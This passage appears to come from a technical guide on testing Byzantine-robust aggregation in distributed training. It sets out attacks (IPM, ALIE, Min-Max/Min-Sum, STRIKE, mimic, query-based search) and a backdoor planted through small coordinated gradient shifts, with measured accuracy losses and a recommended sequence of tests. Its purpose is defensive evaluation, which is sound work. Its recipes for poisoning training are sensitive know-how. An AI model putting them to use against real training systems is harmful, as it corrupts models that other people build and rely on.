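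| All robust rules tie | The test cannot rank them. | Their results under a stronger attack |
| Robust rules differ, in the same order as without an attack | The differences reflect how efficiently they use honest gradients. | Whether larger batches close the gaps |
| A rule passes with more Byzantine workers than its guarantee allows | Independent noise doesn't exploit the missing guarantee. | An attack in which the Byzantine workers coordinate |

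## Why a pass may not carry over to stronger attacks

A rule that passes the random gradient test has handled errors that are usually large but point in random directions. A deliberate attacker can push in a consistently harmful direction, coordinate the Byzantine workers, stay close to the honest gradients, and adapt to the aggregation rule. The random gradient attack uses none of these tactics, each of which has helped to defeat rules that handle large noise easily.

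### A consistent direction

An attack's direction matters, for example, when the defence is the coordinate-wise median. Suppose 15 workers are honest and 6 are Byzantine, so the median in each coordinate is the eleventh-smallest of 21 values. If the Byzantine workers send large random values, about half fall on each side of the honest ones, so the median stays near the middle honest value, the eighth-smallest, and has no average bias.

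If all six values lie far below the honest ones, the median is the fifth-smallest honest value. With Gaussian sampling noise, this value is on average $0.52s$ below the true gradient, where $s$ is the spread of the honest values.

Random noise and the one-sided attack cause errors of similar size in a single round. With $s = 0.01$ and $d = 100{,}000$, the median's error has a typical length of 1.2 under random noise and 1.9 under the one-sided attack. Over many rounds, random errors largely cancel, but one-sided errors add up. After 500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, the random errors have moved a typical parameter by about 0.009 and the one-sided errors by about 0.26.

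The attackers can also choose the side separately in each coordinate. If they send low values where the true gradient is positive and high values where it is negative, all $d$ shifts work against the gradient. A gradient of length 1, spread evenly over the coordinates, measures 0.0032 in each, while the shift is 0.0052. The expected update then points backwards and has about 63% of the gradient's length. Batches four times as large would halve $s$ and make the update point forwards again, but with only 18% of the gradient's length.

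In inner product manipulation (IPM), attackers send $-\epsilon$ times the mean of the honest gradients. They aim to make the inner product between the update and the true gradient negative, so that a small step increases the loss.

The experiments in *Fall of Empires* use CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, and the attack starts only after training has made some progress. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed at $\epsilon = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and stalled at $\epsilon = 0$. It kept learning at $\epsilon = -10$, where the Byzantine workers sent an exaggerated version of the correct gradient. It failed at $\epsilon = 0.1$ because 12 identical values among 25 are the median unless all 13 honest values lie on the same side of them, so the attackers almost entirely determine the result.

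With 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed at small $\epsilon$ and even at $\epsilon = 1$, but withstood large values. A small example from the same paper shows how the failure happens. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers each send −0.1. For each value, Krum adds up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then returns the value with the lowest sum. The sum is 0.0244 for a Byzantine value and 0.0304 for the best honest one, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

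The same calculation for high-dimensional gradients shows when each multiple works against Krum in the 25-worker setup:

| ε | Krum selects a Byzantine vector when the gradient is shorter than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 s√d |
| 0.5 | 2.2 s√d |
| 1 | 1.6 s√d |
| 10 | 0.14 s√d |

At $\epsilon = 10$, Krum hardly ever selects an attacker's vector. This also explains why Krum withstood the reversed gradients in the experiments by Blanchard and colleagues, where the attackers scaled them to a large length.

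*Fall of Empires* similarly explains why the median succeeded against workers with flipped labels in earlier tests by Yin and colleagues. Those workers' gradients probably lay on both sides of the honest ones, as random gradients do.

### Coordination

Byzantine workers can improve their scores under Krum by sending identical vectors, which form a cluster as large random vectors never do. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) uses this to attack a single model parameter. Every Byzantine worker sends the honest mean with a number $\gamma$ added to one coordinate, and the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the rule still selects one of these vectors.

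The stronger attack exploits the fact that Euclidean distance measures the size of a deviation but not how it is spread across coordinates. A deviation of $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates has length $s\sqrt{d}$, the same as a deviation of $s\sqrt{d}$ in only one coordinate. Random noise spreads its deviation evenly, while the stronger attack puts all of it where it can do the most damage.

In El Mhamdi and colleagues' MNIST experiment with Krum, 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones trained a network of about 80,000 parameters. If each attacker had chosen a different coordinate, Krum would have selected one of their vectors only for $\gamma$ below about $1.0\,s\sqrt{d}$. When all 27 send the same vector, the limit rises to about $5.2\,s\sqrt{d}$, which is almost 1,500 times the honest spread in that coordinate. They likewise estimated that the limit grows with both $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{q}$.

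The attack lasted only the first 50 epochs, but Krum and the medoid had still not recovered by epoch 1,000. The paper calls the medoid "GeoMed", which is easy to mistake for the geometric median. Minimum diameter averaging did recover, in a smaller test with 6 honest and 5 Byzantine workers. On CIFAR-10, where the attack never stopped, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy and the medoid failed to produce a useful model.

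The learning rate also mattered. With 9 Byzantine workers among 39 on MNIST, Krum and the medoid failed at an initial rate of 1 but still learned at 0.2, though very slowly.

The same paper proposes a defence called Bulyan, which uses a rule such as Krum to select $n-2q$ vectors one at a time. In each coordinate, Bulyan then averages the $n-4q$ selected values closest to their median, so a huge value in one coordinate is left out. It requires $n \ge 4q+3$, and 39 workers is exactly the minimum when 9 are Byzantine. In these tests, Bulyan did as well as averaging only the honest gradients.

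### Closeness to honest gradients

About a year after Bulyan was introduced, *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can defeat it without a large deviation in any coordinate. In each coordinate, their attack, ALIE, adds a small multiple $z$ of the honest gradients' spread to their mean. At $z = 1$, the resulting vector is no farther from the honest mean than a typical honest gradient.

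To choose $z$, the attackers work out how many honest values they need on their side of the median, $r = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - q$. They take the largest $z$ for which $\Phi(z) < (n-r)/n$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Every Byzantine worker then sends the mean plus $z$ times the spread. If 24 of the 50 workers are Byzantine, $r$ is 2 and $z$ is 1.75.

This formula gives a slightly too large $z$ because it divides by all 50 workers, although only 26 are honest. On average, only one of those 26 will send a value more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by 26 instead gives a $z$ of about 1.4. Baruch and colleagues used at most 1.5 in their experiments, to allow for errors in estimating the mean and standard deviation.

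Attackers lose little by staying close to the honest workers' values. In the example with 15 honest and 6 Byzantine workers, the formula gives $z = 0.71$, and the attack shifts the median by about $0.46s$ on average, compared with $0.52s$ for arbitrarily extreme values.

The attackers don't have to see the honest workers' gradients either. If all workers draw from the same data, the attackers can compute ordinary gradients themselves and use these to estimate the mean and spread of the honest ones.

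In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 20% of 51 workers were Byzantine and $z$ was 1. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The accuracy losses that Baruch and colleagues report must be percentages of that figure, not percentage points, because Krum's loss is greater than 59.6%.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | about 43% |
| Average of the values nearest the median | 45% | about 33% |
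| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Plain averaging did best, though it is the one rule that large random noise reliably destroys. It dilutes the Byzantine shift among all the workers, whereas Krum may return a Byzantine vector undiluted. The rule in the second row, which the paper calls "TrimmedMean", closely resembles mean-around-median, the rule that withstood all four attacks in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Those attacks all used extreme values. Discarding the values farthest from the median doesn't help when the Byzantine ones are among the nearest.

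Attackers can also use small deviations to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. In one test, 12 of 51 workers trained the model to assign any image with a bright square in one corner to class 0. On MNIST, the model assigned at least 99.9% of such images to that class under each of the three robust rules. Accuracy on ordinary images was at least 95.2%, compared with 96.1% without an attack, so test accuracy alone would have given little sign of the backdoor.

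### Adaptation to the rule

The attacks so far follow fixed recipes with one or two adjustable numbers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), treat the choice of vector as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from a mean of honest gradients $\bar v$, picks a direction $p$, and sends

$$b = \bar v + \gamma p$$

from every Byzantine worker. A search then finds the most damaging $\gamma$. It starts with a large value and moves up or down in ever smaller steps, depending on whether the current vector meets a chosen condition.

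If the attacker knows the aggregation rule, they derive the condition from it. Against Krum, for example, they search for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects a Byzantine vector. If they don't know the rule, they can use one of two general conditions. Min-Max keeps the Byzantine vector's greatest distance to any honest gradient below the greatest distance between two honest gradients. Min-Sum keeps the sum of the Byzantine vector's squared distances to the honest gradients below the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

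The direction of a malicious gradient matters as much as its distance from the honest ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried the reversed mean gradient, the reversed signs of that mean, and the negative of the honest gradients' spread in each coordinate. Against Krum on MNIST, reversed signs cut accuracy by 24.1 percentage points, but the reversed mean raised it by 4.7. An attacker can find the best direction in advance by simulating training with the Byzantine workers' own data.

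In the CIFAR-10 tests with AlexNet, 20% of the 50 workers were Byzantine. Attacks tailored to each aggregation rule reduced accuracy by 43.6 points for Krum, 45.8 for the trimmed mean and 40.9 for the median. ALIE reduced it by 9.9, 22.8 and 20.7 points, respectively. A rule that loses a moderate amount of accuracy under ALIE can therefore lose much more under an attack tailored to it.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) goes further by letting the attacker query the aggregation rule during training. The study combined robust aggregation with Muon, an optimiser that makes the update for each weight matrix approximately orthogonal. It trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest workers and 5 Byzantine ones. The server averaged the workers' vectors in random pairs (bucketing), then took the geometric median of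 these averages.

In each round, the attacker tried four candidate vectors on the rule and sent the one whose output agreed least with the honest mean.

| Rule | No attack | Attack with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 88.7% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 88.1% | 36.5% |

Under the earlier, milder attacks tested by Malinovsky and colleagues, averaging matched or beat the geometric median in every comparison. Two of those attacks sent negative multiples of the honest mean. When 5 of 25 workers send the mean reversed, the average still points in the same direction at 60% of the length, and length has little effect on Muon's update. Because averaging never failed, those results gave little evidence about the geometric median. Averaging did fail under the attack with queries, and the geometric median limited the damage without preventing it. Malinovsky and colleagues point out that this attack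 searched only four candidates, so a better attacker could do more harm.

### Heterogeneous data

In federated learning, honest workers usually have different data and therefore different gradients, so an attacker's gradient can deviate further without standing out. If sampling noise has a spread of 0.01 and the workers' true gradients have a spread of 0.03, the total honest spread is about 0.032. Batches 100 times as large lower it only to about 0.030, because they reduce the sampling noise but not the differences between workers.

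Some of the resulting error is unavoidable. Let $G^2$ be the largest possible average squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound for this setting. In the worst case, any training method leaves a gradient whose squared length is at least proportional to $(q/n)\,G^2$, however long training continues.

Large random noise doesn't test any of this, because a vector with $\sigma = 200$ stands out just as clearly when the honest spread is 0.03 as when it is 0.01.

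In the mimic attack, the Byzantine workers all send a copy of one honest worker's gradient. With 14 honest and 6 Byzantine workers, seven of the 20 vectors Krum receives are identical. Each of the seven has six neighbours at distance zero, so its score is half that of the other vectors, and Krum selects one of them every time. If all workers have similar data, the result is no worse than training on one worker's gradients. If the Byzantine workers copy a worker that has seen only two of ten classes, the model learns only those two.

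The STRIKE attack uses the shape of the honest gradients' distribution. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that with heterogeneous data, many honest gradients form a dense group some distance from the overall mean. Most robust rules favour dense groups.

1. The attacker computes the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest gradients. The direction from the mean to the median points roughly towards the dense group.
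2. The attacker picks the $n-2q$ honest gradients that lie farthest in this direction.
3. Each Byzantine worker sends the average of this group, shifted away from the overall mean but no farther from any member than the group's own diameter.

The selected honest vectors and the $q$ Byzantine ones total $n-q$, the number of vectors the server expects from honest workers. The remaining $q$ honest vectors look like the outliers.

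Liu and colleagues compared seven attacks on several datasets. The table shows accuracy under four of the attacks, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. DnC is a defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that removes vectors far out along the direction of greatest variance.

| Data and rule | ALIE | IPM | Mimic | STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
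| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 57.9% | 47.6% | 56.0% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, centred clipping | 63.1% | 58.8% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 68.1% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 22.1% |
| FEMNIST, median | 58.4% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 55.2% |
| FEMNIST, DnC | 77.4% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 17.6% |

The last row shows that a defence that passes even strong tests may still fail against a new attack. DnC's designers had tested it against an attack built for it, and none of the six older attacks in the comparison brought it below 75% on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, STRIKE's lead over the best older attack was often within the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the honest gradients are less skewed there.

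In the Muon experiments, accuracy under the same attack fell as the workers' data became more heterogeneous. With 8 of 25 workers using IPM, accuracy was 90.1% with fairly even data, 86.9% with moderately uneven data, and 69.1% when the mix of classes differed greatly between workers.

Momentum on the workers doesn't remove these differences, and too much of it can reduce accuracy. Under an attack that shifted the honest mean against its own sign in each coordinate, accuracy was 73.4% without momentum. It rose to 82.7% when each new gradient had a weight of 0.3 in the running average, but fell to 51.0% with more momentum, at a weight of 0.03.

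### No single order of strength

The ranking of the attacks changes with the rule and the dataset, so testing only the strongest attack is not enough. The next table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured when the attacker knew all the honest gradients. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes.

| Data and rule | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored to the rule |
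|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AlexNet), Krum | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (AlexNet), trimmed mean | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| MNIST, Krum | 12.4 | 0.1 | 28.5 | 33.9 |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 9.2 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Purchase, Krum | −15.8 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 15.7 | 79.5 | 61.7 | 78.8 |

Min-Max had no effect on Krum's accuracy on MNIST but severely reduced it on Purchase. ALIE raised Krum's accuracy on Purchase by almost 16 points, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to a regularising effect of its small deviations. Even the tailored attack wasn't always the strongest, because it fixes the direction in advance and searches only over the distance.

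Uneven distances between honest gradients explain part of the pattern. If all honest gradients were equally far apart, Min-Max and Min-Sum would allow nearly the same deviation, about $s$ per coordinate. In practice, one unusually distant pair is enough to loosen the Min-Max limit. The resulting vectors can be too far out for Krum to select, but they do more damage to a rule that includes them in an average.

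The attack's effect also depends on the model and on when the attack starts. In the Muon experiments, a strong version of the attack against the sign of the mean left ResNet-18 at 30.4% accuracy when it ran from the start of training. When it began after 500 rounds without an attack, and with a lower learning rate, accuracy was still 83.7% after 200 more rounds. The same attack barely affected a small language model, whose perplexity per byte (a measure of prediction error, minimum 1) rose from 1.875 to 1.938.

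### Proofs, omniscience and ordinary faults

None of these results contradicts a correct proof. A guarantee for arbitrary Byzantine vectors covers ALIE, IPM and any future attack, as long as its assumptions hold. In the 25-worker setup of *Fall of Empires*, for example, Krum's original theorem requires a gradient longer than $58.6\,s\sqrt{d}$, but by the calculation above, IPM at $\epsilon = 0.1$ succeeds only when the gradient is shorter than $3.0\,s\sqrt{d}$.

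A guarantee can still be weaker than a user needs. With 15 honest and 6 Byzantine workers, the one-sided attack on the median can reverse the direction of the update, even though the squared error is only about 0.33 times the scatter of the honest vectors. No rule can guarantee a ratio below 0.67 for these numbers of workers, so even an ideal rule's guarantee would permit this error. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that training can converge exactly as a theorem predicts and still end at a useless model.

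Critics of omniscient attacks usually object that the attacker would have to intercept every other worker's message before sending anything. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr themselves say that an adversary who knows both the gradients and the rule has "limited practical significance" and is mainly useful for measuring how severe the threat could be.

But the objection is weak when every worker has similar data. In the median example, six attackers who average their own gradients would guess the sign of the true gradient correctly in about 78% of coordinates, which is enough to shrink the expected update to 8% of the gradient. In the AlexNet experiments, attackers who knew the rule but saw only their own gradients reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by 45.0 points, compared with 45.8 for fully informed attackers.

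The objection is stronger when data differ widely or when the server uses only a few workers at a time. Against Krum on FEMNIST, the tailored attack's effect fell from 30.0 points to 2.9 when the attacker lost access to the honest gradients. When the server drew 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 workers in each round, the fully informed attack on the trimmed mean had an effect of 14.0 points instead of 45.8, because many rounds included few or no attackers.

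Random faults also deserve protection in their own right, since an organisation that owns all its machines may worry more about corrupted memory than about colluding workers. Averaging did best against ALIE, but a single worker sending large random vectors can destroy it, so the noise test remains necessary. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker could assign one Byzantine worker to break plain averaging while the others run ALIE.

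### Tests to run after random noise

The tests below start with fixed attacks that take little compute and end with searches that evaluate the rule many times in each round. The tests can reuse the noise test's model, data, seeds, learning rates and control runs. A claim based on any row applies only to the numbers of workers, batch sizes and attack strengths tested.

| Test | Settings to try | What a pass supports |
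|---|---|---|
| IPM | ε = 0.1, 1 and 10 | The model keeps learning when Byzantine workers agree on a harmful direction |
| One-coordinate attack | The largest γ the rule accepts, both for a short period at the start and throughout training | Colluding workers can't ruin the model through a single parameter |
| ALIE with the attackers' own data | z from 0.25 to 1.5 | The rule tolerates small coordinated shifts by attackers who can't see other workers' gradients |
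| Min-Max and Min-Sum with all honest gradients | All three directions | The rule withstands these searches by well-informed attackers who don't know which rule the server uses |
| Attack tailored to the rule, with queries | The complete defence, including any clipping, bucketing or momentum | The rule withstands an adaptive search of the stated size |
| Mimic, STRIKE and the most damaging attack so far, on heterogeneous data | Several degrees of difference between workers | The earlier claims extend to data as uneven as those tested |

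A pass means the robust rule stays close to the average of the honest workers' gradients. Plain averaging should fail in the stronger settings, but it may well succeed in the ALIE and mimic tests. If it does, the useful comparison is whether the robust rule does worse than plain averaging.

The main result should be the lowest accuracy across all the attacks, not the average, because a real attacker would choose the most damaging one. A better attack could lower that figure further. It also helps to report accuracy on the worst class. In the Muon experiments, the milder version of the attack against the sign of the mean left overall accuracy at 74.0%, but accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

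## Running the test on other training systems

In the setup so far, every worker sends a full gradient to one server. Other training systems exchange different messages or add their own noise. These differences change what the random vector replaces and what noise scale makes the test fair.

| System | What the random vector replaces | What to compare σ with |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | a whole model | the size of a typical weight, and the disagreement between honest models |
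| Pipeline-parallel | the signals that pass between layers | the spread of the same signal at the same layer |
| Sign-only | one sign per coordinate | nothing, since σ has no effect |
| Differentially private | a gradient plus privacy noise | the sampling noise and the privacy noise combined |

### Decentralised training

Decentralised training has no server. Each machine, or agent, keeps its own model, exchanges it with its neighbours, combines the models it receives and takes a gradient step on its own data. A Byzantine agent therefore sends a random model instead of a random gradient.

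A server multiplies a random gradient by the learning rate before applying it to the model, whereas an agent averages a random model directly into its own. The same σ is therefore far more destructive under plain averaging. At a learning rate of 0.01, a random gradient needs σ = 10,000 to move the parameters as far as a random model with σ = 100.

Noise with mean zero also pulls the weights towards zero. If random models make up a fifth of an agent's average, each of the agent's weights shrinks by a fifth every round, even when σ = 0. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is equivalent to weight decay with a coefficient of 20, while common values are well below 1. The accuracy of a softmax regression may not reflect all of this damage, because shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change which class scores highest.

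Robust rules, on the other hand, are less vulnerable here to small noise centred on zero. Such noise blends in with honest gradients, which scatter around a true gradient that is often close to zero. Honest models that roughly agree are close to one another but usually not to zero, so an attacker has to centre the noise on the current model to hide it. This is easy because the neighbours send their models anyway. A decentralised test should include this version, with σ close to the size of the disagreement between honest models.

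*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* uses the simpler, zero-mean version with σ = 100. It trains softmax regression on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) with 100 agents, 20 of them Byzantine. Any two agents are neighbours with probability 0.5, so each agent has about 50 neighbours, about 10 of them Byzantine. Under plain averaging, the noise moves each parameter by about 6.3 per round.

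Plain averaging failed, and all five robust methods did well. Two of these methods use trimmed means. The other three build on an update that uses only the signs of the differences between models:

$$x_w \leftarrow x_w - \alpha\Big(g_w + \lambda \sum_{v} \operatorname{sign}(x_w - x_v)\Big)$$

Here $x_w$ is the agent's model, $g_w$ its gradient, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ a penalty for disagreeing with a neighbour $v$. Each neighbour can move a parameter by at most $\alpha\lambda$ per round, which is 0.00005 with the paper's settings for this attack. Ten random neighbours together typically move it by 0.00016, and the result is practically the same at σ = 10,000.

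The paper's two new methods add variance reduction, which uses stored gradients or a reference model to reduce sampling noise. They learned faster than the other robust methods and reached higher accuracy, especially on Fashion-MNIST, where the sampling noise was larger. As in the tests with a server, the differences between robust methods seem to come mainly from how they use honest gradients.

These results have two limitations. First, the penalty $\lambda$ changed with the attack, like the step size in *RSA*. It was 0.005 under Gaussian noise and 0.0001 under sign flipping. Second, all agents had similar data in the Gaussian runs. When each agent held images of only one class and the Byzantine agents copied an honest agent's model, both trimmed-mean methods failed.

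Decentralised tests also need different measurements. The paper reports the accuracy of one randomly chosen honest agent and the variance between honest models. But some honest agents have more Byzantine neighbours than others. In a network like this one, the worst-placed honest agent typically has about 15 instead of 10, so the lowest accuracy of any honest agent is worth reporting too.

### Pipeline-parallel training

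Pipeline parallelism splits a model that is too large for one machine into successive stages of one or more layers. In the forward pass, each stage sends its outputs, called activations, to the next. In the backward pass, it sends the gradient of the loss with respect to its inputs, called the activation gradient, to the previous stage. A Byzantine machine can replace either signal. The receiving machine uses the corrupted vector directly, so an aggregation rule has no comparable vectors to combine.

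*SENTINEL* instead places trusted verifier machines between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of past signals and uses four distance measures to check how far each new signal deviates from it. The verifier sets a threshold for each measure based on the deviations of signals it has accepted. *SENTINEL* bans a machine after five violations, or immediately if a deviation is more than 100 times the threshold.

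The main experiment trains a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each. A quarter of the machines at each attacked stage are malicious, and a quarter of those are active at a time. The table gives the final validation loss, which was about 3.82 without an attack. The F1 score is 100% when the verifiers ban every malicious machine and no honest one.

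| Signal and corruption | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: standard normal values | 100% | 3.827 | 7.778 |
| Activations: zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations: added Gaussian noise | 88% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Activation gradients: standard normal values | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Activation gradients: zeros | 100% | 3.829 | 3.942 |
| Activation gradients: added Gaussian noise | 100% | 3.828 | 10.813 |
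| Activation gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Activation gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

Without verification, random values ruined training. A loss of 3.82 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). A loss of 7.778 corresponds to about 2,400 tokens, and 9.595 to about 14,700. With SENTINEL, the random values had almost no effect on the final loss.

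Replacing activation gradients with zeros removes all their information but raises the loss by only 0.12. Replacing them with random values raises it by almost 6, so most of that harm comes from the size of the noise. For the activations themselves, zeros do even more damage than random values, so the missing information matters there.

*SENTINEL* uses σ = 1 for both activations and activation gradients, although activations are orders of magnitude larger. This makes the attack on the gradients much stronger relative to their normal size, which fits the detection times. The verifiers took one step on average to ban machines that sent random activation gradients, but about 6.5 steps to ban those that sent random activations. A better test would measure the spread of each signal at each stage and try a range of σ values scaled to that spread.

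The test never detected the subtler corruptions in the last two rows. They left the model 8% to 19% more uncertain about the next token than without an attack, a modest but not negligible loss. The paper proves that the threshold limits how far undetected corruption can shift the result, and the experiments are consistent with this.

Random values remained easy to detect in two larger runs, one with 256 machines and one with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, with an F1 score of 100% in both. Gaussian noise added to honest activations was much harder to detect. The verifiers found only 26% of the machines responsible in the first run and none in the second, although the final loss in the second was only 0.015 higher than with random values. A defence that detects vectors replaced with random values may therefore miss noise added to honest ones.

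The results also rely on favourable conditions. All machines are honest for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, and the machines that run the first layer and the last two layers are always honest.

Pipeline systems often train several copies of each stage and average the copies' parameter gradients. *SENTINEL* doesn't check this averaging step, so the step still needs a robust rule and the ordinary random gradient test. Adding Krum or Bulyan at this step did not disrupt training, but the attackers in that experiment corrupted only the signals between stages. The defences are therefore compatible, but the experiment didn't test whether the combination withstands attacks on both the signals and the parameter gradients.

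### Sign-only communication

To save bandwidth, workers can send only the sign of each gradient coordinate. In signSGD with majority vote, the server takes the more common sign for each coordinate and moves the parameter a fixed step in the opposite direction. In *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, Sohn, Han and colleagues describe the scheme as an election in which each worker has one vote per coordinate.

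A random gradient then becomes a random sign in each coordinate. Because the Gaussian noise has mean zero, the sign is positive half the time whether σ is 0.001 or 10,000, so the tester doesn't need to choose a noise scale. The exception is σ = 0, where the result depends on how the code treats the sign of zero. If it counts zero as positive, every attacker votes positive in every coordinate, which is a different and stronger attack.

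Suppose 9 honest workers each independently have the right sign in some coordinate with probability 0.8, and 6 Byzantine workers vote at random. The vote is right if at least 8 of the 15 signs are right.

| Honest workers right | Probability | Random votes needed | Chance of getting them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 43.62% | 0 | 100% | 43.62% |
| 7 | 30.20% | 1 | 98.44% | 29.73% |
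| 6 | 17.62% | 2 | 89.06% | 15.69% |
| 5 | 6.61% | 3 | 65.63% | 4.34% |
| 4 or fewer | 1.96% | 4 or more | 34.38% or less | 0.60% |

The products add up to 94.0%. If the attackers instead know the true sign and always send its opposite, only the first row counts. The vote is then right 43.6% of the time, so the parameter moves the wrong way more often than not.

The next table adds other behaviours and a harder coordinate, where each honest worker is right only 55% of the time. With Gaussian sampling noise, an honest worker is right 80% of the time when the coordinate's gradient is $0.84s$ and 55% of the time when it is $0.13s$, where $s$ is the spread among honest workers.

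| What the other six workers do | Vote right (80% coordinate) | Vote right (55% coordinate) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly | 99.6% | 65.4% |
| Don't vote | 98.0% | 62.1% |
| Vote at random | 94.0% | 59.4% |
| Reverse their own estimates | 72.7% | 53.2% |
| Reverse the true sign | 43.6% | 3.9% |

Random votes can't turn the majority against the gradient on average, however many there are. With 5 honest workers and 10 random voters, the vote in the easier coordinate is still right about 80% of the time. A sign-only system will therefore pass the random gradient test even when most of its workers are Byzantine. The test can be used to find bugs, but checking whether the vote is robust requires another attack, such as reversed signs.

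*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) proves that the vote converges against "blind" adversaries as long as they are a minority. A blind adversary multiplies each coordinate of its own gradient by a number chosen before it sees that gradient. The definition covers random signs and reversed estimates, which leave the vote right more than half the time in both columns. It doesn't cover an attacker who knows the true sign, so the 43.6% does not contradict the theorem.

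Sohn and colleagues strengthen the vote by giving each worker several portions of the data. A worker computes a sign for each portion and sends the majority sign, and the server takes the majority of the workers' votes. One version guarantees the same result as an attack-free vote over all the portions. But with 15 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, their formula gives an average of 13.9 of the 15 portions per worker, so each worker does nearly as much work as if it processed all the data alone.

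A version that needs less computation assigns the portions at random, and two or three per worker were enough to help considerably. Sohn and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with Byzantine workers that reversed their estimates. In the settings with the largest Byzantine shares, including 6 of 15 workers, the extra data improved accuracy by 15% to 30% over the ordinary vote. The benefit would probably have been much smaller with random signs, because they do much less damage to the ordinary vote.

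### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits what a worker's messages can reveal about any single training example. Replacing one example may change the probability of any message by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. To achieve this without trusting the server, each honest worker shortens its gradients to a maximum length $C$ and adds Gaussian noise itself. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, use noise with a standard deviation of

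$$\tau = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\epsilon}$$

in each coordinate, where $b$ is the batch size. The honest spread rises from $s$ to $\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}$, and σ should be compared with this larger value.

The privacy noise can easily be larger than the gradient. In their experiments, $C$ is 0.01, $\delta$ is one in a million and the model has 69 parameters. The table shows the noise for $\epsilon = 0.2$.

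| Batch size | τ | Length of the noise vector | Compared with the longest possible gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.44 | 44 times as long |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.088 | 8.8 times as long |
| 500 | 0.0011 | 0.0088 | 0.88 times as long |

With batches of 50, an honest message is mostly Gaussian noise, and a random attacker with σ = τ sends a very similar message. The attacker can choose this σ without seeing any data, because every worker must know the privacy settings to follow the protocol. Krum's small-noise condition, which usually matters only late in training, can then hold from the first round.

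A matched attacker does little direct harm, though. Its vector is about as noisy as an honest one and lacks only the small gradient, so plain averaging loses some signal but gains almost no noise. Noise with σ = 200 stands out as clearly as before. A sweep of σ should therefore concentrate on values around $\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}$. It also needs another control run, with privacy noise but no attack, since the privacy noise alone may stop the model from learning.

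Coordinated attackers can exploit the larger spread much more effectively. Guerraoui and colleagues show that the usual condition for $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience becomes very hard to meet in large models. For Krum and the median, the batch size must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{nd}$. For minimum diameter averaging, either the batch size must grow with $\sqrt{d}$ or the tolerable share of Byzantine workers must shrink accordingly. They estimate that ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000.

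The experiments used minimum diameter averaging with 11 workers, 5 of them Byzantine and attacking with ALIE or IPM. With batches of 50, the model trained adequately under either the privacy noise or the attack, but did noticeably worse under both. Batches of 500 removed the problem. With batches of 10, the privacy noise hampered training even without an attack.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) returned to the problem in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* and reached a more hopeful result. They first proved that no rule can meet the original condition everywhere once workers add any privacy noise, because the gradient shrinks to zero near a minimum and the noise does not. They then relaxed the condition and showed that training still reaches a region where the gradient is small. Larger batches help because $\tau$ falls roughly in proportion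 to the batch size, while sampling noise falls only with its square root.

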